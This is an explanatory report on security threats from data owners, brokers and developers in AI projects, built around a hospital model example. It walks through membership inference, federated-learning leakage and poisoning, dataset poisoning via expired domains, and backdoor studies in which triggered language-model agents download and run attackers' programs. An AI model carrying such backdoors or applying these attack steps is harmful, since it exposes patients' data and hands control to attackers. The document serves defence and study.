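For personal data, ENISA equates the data owner with the "data controller". In EU data protection law, the controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A "processor", such as a cloud host, handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller has most of the legal duties. It needs a lawful reason for using the data, has to keep it secure, and must respond when people ask for a copy or correction of their data.

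ENISA's equation of data owner with controller works for a hospital that uses its own records to treat its own patients, but less well once the records are shared. Suppose a partner hospital sends the network 4,000 records. The partner remains the controller for their use in treatment, because it still decides how they are used there. If the network decides to train a model on the copies, it becomes a controller for the training, perhaps jointly with the partner. ENISA assigns an owner to a dataset, but under the law a controller is responsible for a particular use of the data. A security team that writes "owner: partner hospital" next to the file could therefore wrongly conclude that the network has no obligations to those patients.

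"Owner" also suggests more freedom than a controller has. A hospital can sell its servers, but holding patient records does not entitle it to sell them, and patients can sometimes demand that it erase them. Erasing records is harder after a model has been trained on them, because deleting a row from a table does not remove its influence on the model.

Some data has an owner but no controller in the sense used in data protection law. An unpublished mathematical proof, for example, describes nobody, so the law largely doesn't apply to it, but its author may badly want to keep it private. The threat model should therefore record who decides how each dataset is used and, separately, whom it describes. The interests of these two groups can conflict, as when a hospital might prefer to keep quiet about a leak that its patients would want to know about.

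### How owners can spoil a model

Data owners can do damage without falsifying records. ENISA's threat table includes owners who withhold data for business reasons and owners who don't know their raw data well enough to supply good data.

Suppose a partner has treated 1,000 heart patients, of whom 250 came back within a month. In 150 of those cases an operation had gone badly, and the partner leaves them out of its file because it fears lawsuits. Of the remaining 850 patients, 100 came back, so the readmission rate in the file is about 12% instead of 25%. The model will learn that heart patients are fairly safe to send home. Every row in the file is accurate, so to detect the omission the network would have to compare the number of records with an outside figure, such as the number of discharges the partner reported to a health authority.

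Owners also have good reasons to hold data back. Data protection law requires them to share only what the purpose requires, and an outsider can't easily tell legal caution from commercial self-interest. The network can at least ask each partner to state what it left out and why, since a gap does much less harm when the developer knows about it.

Data owners' ignorance of gaps in their data may be harder to deal with than their secrecy. Each partner hospital's records show only readmissions to that hospital, so a patient readmitted elsewhere looks like a success. The partner may never have thought about this. When the developer explores the data statistically before training, it would probably notice if a fifth of the entries in one column were zero because clerks typed zero for "unknown", but patients readmitted elsewhere leave no such sign. The developer could find them by linking records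 across hospitals, but owners resist this kind of combining.

### Membership inference

Data owners are also at risk, because a trained model can reveal facts about the records used to train it. With medical records, the patient suffers most of the harm, but the owner faces legal consequences and may lose its patients' trust.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Shokri and colleagues with introducing membership inference, the test of whether a record was in the training set. Their method relied on "shadow models", imitations of the target that the attacker trains. Suppose that one partner is an addiction clinic, and an insurer wants to know whether a client was a patient there. The insurer already has the client's medical details, including a return to hospital within a month. It would go about it like this:

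1. Collect records of similar patients from any available source.
2. Train 200 shadow models on samples of these records, and include the client's record in half of them.
3. Enter the client's details into every shadow model. Those that trained on the record might estimate a readmission risk of around 80%, and the others around 60%.
4. Enter the same details into the hospital's model, which gives 78%.
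5. Compare the results. A figure of 78% is much more typical of the models that trained on the record, so the client's record was probably in the hospital's training data.

The attack works because models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, which is called overfitting. Removing names from the training data does not prevent the attack, since the insurer already has the record and knows whose it is. Showing users a plain flag instead of a percentage makes the attack harder.

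Large language models are harder targets. They train on so much text, with so few passes over it, that they overfit less to any single document. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), existing attacks on a language model's initial training data do no better than random guessing under rigorous tests. Some earlier tests compared old training documents with newer documents from outside the training set, so an attack could score well just by telling old documents from new ones. *Beyond Data Privacy* also warns that researchers are developing stronger attacks.

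Membership inference attacks work markedly better after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), one attack on one dataset caught 30% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Eleven other attacks caught between 10% and 28% at the same rate of false alarms, and random guessing would catch 10%. With false alarms limited to 1%, the first attack caught only about 5%.

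The danger depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a language model on notes about 1,000 patients, and a stranger uses the 30% attack on 10,000 people, including all of those patients. The attack flags 300 of the patients and 900 other people, so three out of four flags are wrong. But if an insurer already thought someone had a 50% chance of being one of the patients, a flag would raise that chance to 75%.

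Language models can also repeat text from their training data. An attacker can generate a large amount of text with a model, then use membership inference to pick out the passages that probably came from that data. The readmission model outputs only a risk, so it cannot repeat a record, but a model that drafts discharge letters could.

The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. Under its simplest form, including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, a limit the developer sets by choosing ε. With ε = 1, an attack with a false alarm rate of 1% can identify at most about 2.7% of the training records. A smaller ε gives more protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

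The same technique could help data owners who suspect that a company used their data without permission. Some recent attacks combine weak signals from many documents to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset, though this is of little use to someone who wants to learn about one patient.

### Federated learning

The partner hospitals might refuse to hand over their records at all. Federated learning lets them train a model together while each keeps its records on its own computers. A coordinator, here the hospital network, sends every partner the current model. Each partner trains it briefly on local records and returns the new parameters, the model's internal numbers. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to partners with more records, and sends out the result for the next round:

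*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Here *w*₁ is the first partner's value for a parameter, *n*₁ is the number of records that partner trained on, and *k* is the number of partners. For example, the parameter that sets how much earlier admissions add to a patient's estimated risk might start the round at 0.20.

| Partner | Records | Share of all records | Value returned | Share × value |
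|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The new shared value is 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.32. Everybody benefits from 10,000 patients, and no record has left its hospital.

**What an update reveals.** The returned parameters can still give a record away. Suppose a partner trains on just one new patient, who is 71, has had three earlier admissions and lives alone. In a simple model (logistic regression), one training step changes the parameter for each fact by

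learning rate × (outcome − predicted risk) × the patient's value for that fact

The model also has a constant term, which changes by the learning rate times the difference between the outcome and the predicted risk. With a learning rate of 0.01, a predicted risk of 0.2 and an outcome of 1 (the patient came back), that change is 0.008. The parameters for age, earlier admissions and living alone change by 0.568, 0.024 and 0.008. Anyone who divides these three numbers by the constant term's change gets 71, 3 and 1, which is the patient's record. Because the constant term's change is positive, they also learn that the patient came back.

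With hundreds of patients in a round, the changes are added together, so simple division no longer works. An attacker can still search for a set of invented patients that would have produced the same update, and the search tends to work best when the real group is small. The coordinator could do this without breaking any rules. Security researchers call a party "honest-but-curious" if it follows the agreed steps but tries to learn what it can from what it sees.

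Partners can protect themselves with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator see only the combined update, or with special hardware that hides data from whoever runs the computer. Neither method prevents membership inference attacks on the finished model, which a partner hospital is well placed to attempt.

Suppose C is dishonest and wants the shared value to end up at −0.10, so that the model treats earlier admissions as a sign of low risk. A and B contribute 0.27 between them, so C returns −1.85. C's share of the average is 0.2, so its value contributes −0.37 and brings the average to −0.10. C can make this less conspicuous by overstating how many records it holds. If it claims 12,000 instead of 2,000, its share rises to 0.6, and a value of about −0.39 has the same effect. The coordinator can't check the count because it never sees the records. Unlike a broker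 who sends one bad file, C also receives the current model every round and can adjust what it sends next.

The coordinator could limit how far any partner may move a parameter in one round. With a limit of 0.20, the lowest value C could return is 0.00, and the average would be 0.27 if the record counts were honest. But C could keep pushing the parameter down in later rounds. Using the median of the three values instead of the average would give 0.30 and largely remove C's influence, but only while the other two partners are honest.

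These defences can also disadvantage honest partners. A children's hospital might return very different parameters from the rest because its patients are different, and taking the median would discard its contribution. The defences also conflict with secure aggregation, since a coordinator that sees only the total can't pick out an unusual value. Partners can use cryptography to prove that their updates stay within a limit, but this takes more computing and does not show that the records behind the updates are real. Federated learning suits owners who won't share their records, but it makes their honesty harder to check.

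### Unpublished research in a hosted model

A researcher who pastes a draft into a chatbot is also a data owner in ENISA's sense, because the system uses the draft to perform a task. The provider may also want to train on the draft. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default excludes content from business products and its API. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a discovery close to unpublished work that researchers had been doing with that company's product.

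In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found an enzyme system with a pattern of repeated DNA similar to that of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. About 950 Claude agents had searched for 21 hours with "only high-level direction" from scientists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of the same systems in a private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

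Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre thinks it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says that Claude did not train on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a story from the New York Times. Earlier studies had identified one of the system's three parts, so some overlap could come from published research.

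On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed, under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had proved a similar result for the simpler Euler equations on 15 August. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He does not claim to know that it did, and has called for an independent investigation.

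OpenAI acknowledges that it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and says the proofs differ significantly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

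De-identification gives patients some protection by removing their names from records, but it does little for data owners who want to protect the content itself. For example, a mathematician's unpublished draft still contains the proof after the mathematician's name is removed.

Nothing published so far shows that either company used its customers' work. Which evidence could settle the question depends on how the work might have got through.

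| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Staff or agents opened the customer's sessions | Access logs that the research team cannot edit; full transcripts of the agents' work |
| The model trained on the sessions | The customer's account settings and contract; dated lists of the training data for every version of the model |
| A rumour gave away the method | Emails, internal messages and the first prompts, with dates |
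| Both groups built on published research | The agents' transcripts and the customer's dated drafts, compared with earlier papers |

The company holds most of this, so an investigator would need access to its systems. Popular AI reports that while the agents were working, OpenAI brought in newer versions of a model that was still training, so a single cut-off date would not describe the model's training data. OpenAI could repeat the search with a version from before the pair began using Codex. If that version found the proof, the drafts were not necessary, but a failure would prove little because an older model is also weaker.

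Customers can do little from outside to check whether a model was trained on their data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents an attack that needs only a model's text output. The attacker gives the model the start of a document and measures how closely its continuations match the real one. But OpenAI used an unreleased model, so Buckmaster can't query it. Even with access, he would need to compare the results with those from a similar model that never saw the drafts, and no outsider can train one. The drafts' basic method came from published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so a model trained on their papers but not the drafts might also produce close matches. Jie Zhang and three colleagues argue against treating such attacks as proof in *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*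 (2024).

A customer can prepare a test of whether a provider trains on an uploaded draft. Before uploading it, the customer invents 100 meaningless phrases of the same kind, picks one at random to put in the draft and keeps the other 99 secret. If a later model was not trained on the draft, the planted phrase has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring as the most familiar of the 100. The customer needs a way to measure familiarity, and the provider's filters might remove the phrase before training. A positive result would also show only that the model trained on the draft, not that the draft helped it find a proof.

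The hospital's partners could end up in the same position without using a chatbot themselves. If the contract developer pastes some of the partners' records into a personal account to fix a formatting problem, whether the provider may train on those records depends on the developer's privacy settings. The partners would probably never find out. The network can reduce this risk by banning personal accounts for hospital work and giving the developer a business account that excludes training.

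## Data brokers and other data suppliers

Unlike the partner hospitals, which collected their records while treating patients, the broker collects data in order to sell it. ENISA defines a data provider or broker as a third party that provides data for an AI system, and mentions two types. Commercial brokers collect, store and sell data legally. "Shadow" brokers gather data about people without their knowledge, which ENISA regards as a clear breach of EU data protection law. A buyer may not be able to tell which type it is dealing with, because a commercial broker can resell data it bought from a shadow broker.

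ENISA's definition also covers firms that hire people to label data or to write and grade examples for a model to learn from. If the hospital wanted a language model to draft discharge letters, it could pay such a firm for 5,000 sample letters written by doctors. Compilers of web datasets are suppliers too. They gather text or images from millions of websites and often give the result away, so their users have no contract with them.

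### Bad data from a supplier

ENISA's threat "compromise of data brokers/providers" covers break-ins by outsiders as well as damage that brokers do themselves, on purpose or by accident.

The household incomes in the hospital's file could be wrong because an intruder changed them on the broker's server, because the broker made up households to charge for more rows, or because a faulty script shifted a column down by one. The hospital would receive much the same file in each case.

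ENISA also warns that projects sometimes use data just because it is available. A broker that estimates incomes from online purchases will know little about patients in their eighties, who are the most likely to return to hospital.

Unlike most sellers, a data broker will usually let buyers inspect only a sample before they pay, because a full inspection would give them the data. The broker also picks the sample itself. The hospital is buying income data because it doesn't know the incomes, so it has nothing to check the figures against, and an incorrect income of 31,000 euros would look as plausible as a correct one.

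Testing the model doesn't solve this. The developer tests it on cases held back from training, but the incomes in those cases come from the same broker. If the broker fills every gap with the neighbourhood average, the model learns to work with such figures and passes the test. If the broker switches to zeros a year later, the flags become less accurate and nobody at the hospital knows why. A model with a backdoor would also pass, since the test cases don't contain the trigger.

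### Expired web addresses

Compilers of image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, because copies of the images would take up too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the images from the original websites, which may have changed since the compiler visited them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this by buying domain names that their owners had let lapse. The attacker can then put a different image at an address on the list, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets that image instead of the harmless one the compiler saw.

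In 2023, $60 worth of expired domain names would have given a buyer control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. To find out whether people still downloaded such old datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attack may need far fewer than 40,000 images. In a simulation on their own copy of the dataset, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, from websites whose domain names an attacker could have bought for $1,000. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

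Wikipedia has a related weakness. Developers train models on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before Wikipedia copies it. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but the edit stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected blocks on suspicious accounts to keep the real figure lower.

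One proposed defence against swapped images is for the dataset's compiler to publish a hash of each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and with a secure method such as SHA-256, any change to the file produces a different code. The user's download program computes the hash again and discards the image if the two don't match.

Six datasets adopted hashes after the researchers contacted their compilers, but three datasets released after the paper did not have them. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face images already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection could verify them.

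The check also discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, but a user who required exact matches would have to discard them all. More tolerant hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to get past them.

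A matching hash shows only that the image has not changed since the dataset was compiled. If the image was already poisoned then, the hash will still match.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning mostly as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI.

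The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. If the backdoor took hold, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some variations in the amount of text.

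The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

An earlier study assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length. The attacker would need more for a larger training set, which would make larger models harder to attack. If 250 documents are always enough, the attacker's work stays the same as training sets grow, while the defender has more text to search.

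In its account of the study, Anthropic plays down the benefit to attackers. It says their main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. This is reassuring about strangers on the internet, but it doesn't address the risk from suppliers, because their customers have already agreed to train on whatever they deliver.

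Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that developers often buy such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though there is less research on how practical this would be.

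The study has clear limits. Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious attack, and the largest model was small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from initial training survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data.

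*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) deals with two of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the initial training text of three models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on clean data into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model did so for 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest for 13.1%.

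A request counted as a success for the attacker if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. If every request had the same chance of success, about 8% per try would be enough to produce that score. This is still alarming, since an attacker gets many tries against a busy agent.

The trigger in this test was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The largest model's figure was only 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a customer who ran only those tests would not notice the poisoning.

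Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether a fixed number of documents is enough for this kind of attack. The 92.7% result took about 100 million tokens of poison, more than 200 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. With about 500,000 tokens, the backdoor still worked occasionally in the largest model. Serious attacks may therefore need much more poison to work reliably, but not necessarily to work occasionally. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three poisoning studies, so they are not entirely independent.

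### The breach at Mercor

ENISA lists integrity and availability as the properties at risk when a data broker is compromised, but not confidentiality, although a supplier can learn a lot about its customers. One such supplier is Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI companies and, according to the security news site teiss, connects companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with specialised experts. If an AI company orders 2,000 difficult tax problems with reference answers, its supplier learns something about what the company's next model is meant to do.

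Around the start of April 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident. It said it was one of thousands of organisations affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a running account of the wider attack, lists Mercor as the first confirmed victim. As BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* describes it, the attack went like this:

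1. A hacking group called TeamPCP exploited a badly configured build system to take over Trivy, a tool that programmers use to look for security flaws.
2. Through Trivy, the group obtained the token that LiteLLM's maintainers use to publish new versions.
3. It uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public site from which programmers download such libraries.
4. The malware was built to steal login keys, cloud passwords and access keys for AI services.

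Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* puts the window at just 40 minutes.

It is less clear what the thieves took from Mercor. Lapsus$, a different gang, said it had the company's data. The Record reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes, while BeyondMachines reports that the gang put four terabytes up for auction, which would give it a reason to exaggerate. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told The Record that the company "moved promptly to contain and remediate the incident", but did not immediately answer questions about Lapsus$.

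According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), the breach exposed customer data and AI training information, and Meta stopped working with Mercor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also reports the loss of Meta. But by July, Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its valuation from the previous October. Customers probably shouldn't rely on fear of reputational damage to keep a supplier careful.

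One supplier can also hold the secrets of several rival companies, so a thief who breaks into it might learn the plans of more than one. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese AI developers as customers too.

The people who produce the data are also exposed. According to Hackread, the data that the hackers allegedly reached included profiles of Mercor's job candidates. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covers an accusation that Scale AI, a labelling firm, spies on the workers who train AI. Users of the finished product may also be exposed. In a proposed class action described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies read conversations without the users' consent.

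The hospital has the same problem with its broker. To get its patients' incomes, it would normally send the broker their names, and the list alone reveals who has been in hospital. It could avoid this by buying average incomes for every postcode in the region and matching them to patients on its own computers. The figures would be less precise, but the broker would learn nothing about who the patients are.

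### What checks can catch

**Provenance records.** A provenance record shows where each part of a dataset came from, who collected it and any changes made since. ENISA says that data needs markers of quality, including sample size, collection method and whether the data is real or synthetic. The hospital would have learned from an honest record that the broker fills gaps with averages. But the supplier writes the record, so one that invents households can also invent where they came from. The hospital can at least pick a few entries and ask the original source to confirm them.

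A supplier can sign a file digitally, using a secret key to produce a code that the buyer checks against the file. If someone alters the file on its way to the buyer, the check fails. However, a valid signature doesn't show that the data is accurate, and anyone who steals the key can sign any file as the supplier. In the attack on LiteLLM, the attackers similarly used the maintainers' own publishing token to release malicious versions through the official channel.

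**Sampling.** The hospital could ask 100 patients for their real incomes and compare the answers with the file. If a tenth of the broker's figures are wrong, it should find about ten errors. This is a good way to find widespread carelessness, but a poor way to find a few poisoned documents in a large collection. If a share *p* of the documents is poisoned and the buyer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one is approximately

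1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a buyer who reads 500 documents.

| Documents in the collection | If the attacker plants 250 | If the attacker has to plant 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 71% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% | 71% |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 71% |

Attackers need to poison only a fixed number of documents, so checking a sample of 500 becomes nearly useless as the collection grows. The sample would work equally well however large the collection was if they had to poison a fixed share of it.

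The reader also has to recognise poisoned documents. Gibberish is easy to spot, and a program could search the whole collection for it. Hu and colleagues had more success with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. Someone reading quickly would probably accept such a document.

Anthropic points out that buyers have one advantage. The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the buyer can then examine both the data and the finished model. The hospital should keep an exact copy of every file it receives, so that it can check the old files if researchers publish a better detection method.

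The hospital could buy income data from two brokers and investigate the cases where they disagree. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar check for web data, trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. The comparison fails if both brokers bought their figures from the same source, and requiring sources to agree discards true information that only one of them has. If the hospital sends each broker a list of patients, using a second broker gives thieves another place to steal the list from.

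Before paying for any of this, the hospital could have the developer train one version of the model with the broker's data and one without it. If both versions identify nearly the same patients, the hospital can stop buying from the broker.

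## Developers

The contract developer could do more damage to the hospital's project than the broker or any partner hospital, because its staff work on nearly every part of the project. ENISA describes four jobs under this heading: data engineers, data scientists, designers, who plan the system, and developers in the narrow sense, who write the software and algorithms and keep improving them. At a small contract firm, one or two people may do all four.

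ENISA lists developers, in the broad sense, at every stage of an AI system's life cycle except the final review, which is more stages than it lists for any other party. Developers who work on a stage usually have access to much of what is in it, though not necessarily everything.

| Job | Work on the readmission model | Harm that the access makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chooses what the model predicts, and from which facts | Leaving out a fact that matters |
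| Data engineer | Combines the records from the partners and the broker | Reading, copying, changing or deleting any record |
| Data scientist | Trains and tests the model | Copying the model, or hiding a bad test result |
| Developer (narrow sense) | Writes the program that shows flags to the nurses | Adding hidden behaviour, or leaving a password in the code |

An AI agent working under a developer's login can do the same harm, and so can malicious code in a package that a developer installs, as in the attack on LiteLLM. Developers themselves can harm the hospital on purpose, by mistake, or by leaving.

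### The theft of Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer on the platform that runs its AI data centres, a job that required access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files of such material to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

Ding copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network, but the indictment says this method helped Ding "evade immediate detection". Presumably the PDFs no longer looked like the original documents.

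The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts their total length at more than 2,000 pages. All seven categories of trade secrets in the case concern the hardware and software for training and running models, not a trained model.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had also founded his own company in China, and Google did not know about the company or the emails.

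Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during a trip to China. Ding told an investigator that the files were evidence of his own work, and on 8 December signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies. He did not mention the earlier files. Later that month, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen material to a personal computer.

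On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a company. Google cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the old uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

Google already had most of the measures a security adviser would recommend. It restricted the designs to staff who needed them for their work, but that included Ding. It logged file transfers, but the first of these uploads had been in the logs for 19 months before anyone connected the uploads with a theft. It also had an alarm for employees whose badge scans and logins suggested they were in two places at once. The borrowed badge could have set off this alarm if Ding had logged in from China on the same days.

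The interview on 8 December looks like the best missed opportunity. If Google had searched the older logs before accepting a signed promise, it would probably have found the uploads while Ding still had no copy on a personal computer. The hospital can make it a rule to search old logs after a single unexplained transfer, since the search takes a few hours.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state.

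Judge Chhabria found that by late 2023, months after the main uploads ended, Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, 2026). At an earlier hearing, the judge doubted that conduct in the autumn could prove what Ding intended in April (Courthouse News).

Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was also fined $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). By comparison,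 Anthony Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months for stealing from Google's self-driving car programme, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* (US Department of Justice).

The case shows the risk of building a threat model around motives. It took an 11-day trial and months of argument to sort out whom Ding meant to benefit, and a security team would have far less evidence. A thief also doesn't have to be skilled. The judge called this theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for almost a year at one of the best-defended companies in the world.

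### The link that exposed 38 terabytes

A careless developer can expose far more than a thief would take. In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a download link for some image recognition models in a public code repository. The link contained a token, a kind of key that works for anyone who has the link. Whoever creates such a link decides which files it opens, what visitors can do with them and when it expires.

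The researchers' link gave visitors access to their whole storage account instead of one folder, and let them change and delete files as well as read them. In 2021 someone extended the link's expiry date to 2051.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 and told Microsoft, which disabled it two days later. The account held about 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said the link exposed no customer data.

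Strangers could also have replaced the models, which people were downloading because they trusted Microsoft. The files were in a format that can run code when loaded, so the strangers could have taken over the computers of everyone who used a replacement.

Administrators had little chance of spotting the mistake, because Microsoft's cloud service kept no central list of these file-sharing links. Security training might have helped a little, but people sharing files in a hurry choose the setting that works first time. Making the safe setting the default is more reliable, so that a new link opens one folder, allows only reading and expires after a week.

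The hospital's contract developer might share code with a colleague elsewhere by creating a link to a folder that also contains patient records. If the hospital keeps everything meant for outsiders in a separate storage account, the same mistake would expose nothing private. A separate account costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on the developer being careful.

### When the only expert leaves

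Suppose the developer left hospice patients out of the training data. These patients have gone home to die, and most never return to hospital, but that doesn't mean they are getting better. The developer knew this but didn't document it.

A year later the developer takes another job. The successor notices that 600 records are missing, assumes someone made a mistake and puts them back before retraining. The records are accurate and nobody has attacked the system, but the new model learns from them that some of the sickest patients rarely come back, so it marks other gravely ill people as low risk.

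Asking developers to document their work only partly protects against losing their knowledge, because they can't always tell which of their decisions a stranger would find odd. It is better to test the notes by having someone else rebuild the model from them while the developer is on holiday. If the two versions flag different patients, something important is missing from the notes, and the developer is still available to explain it. The exercise might take a week or two, which is a lot for a small project but less trouble than discovering the gap later.

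ENISA notes that software that automates most of the work of building a model tends to be opaque, and that its results are hard to reproduce. A hospital that uses such software to avoid depending on one expert could end up with a model whose design nobody has ever understood, which is worse than relying on an expert who might leave.

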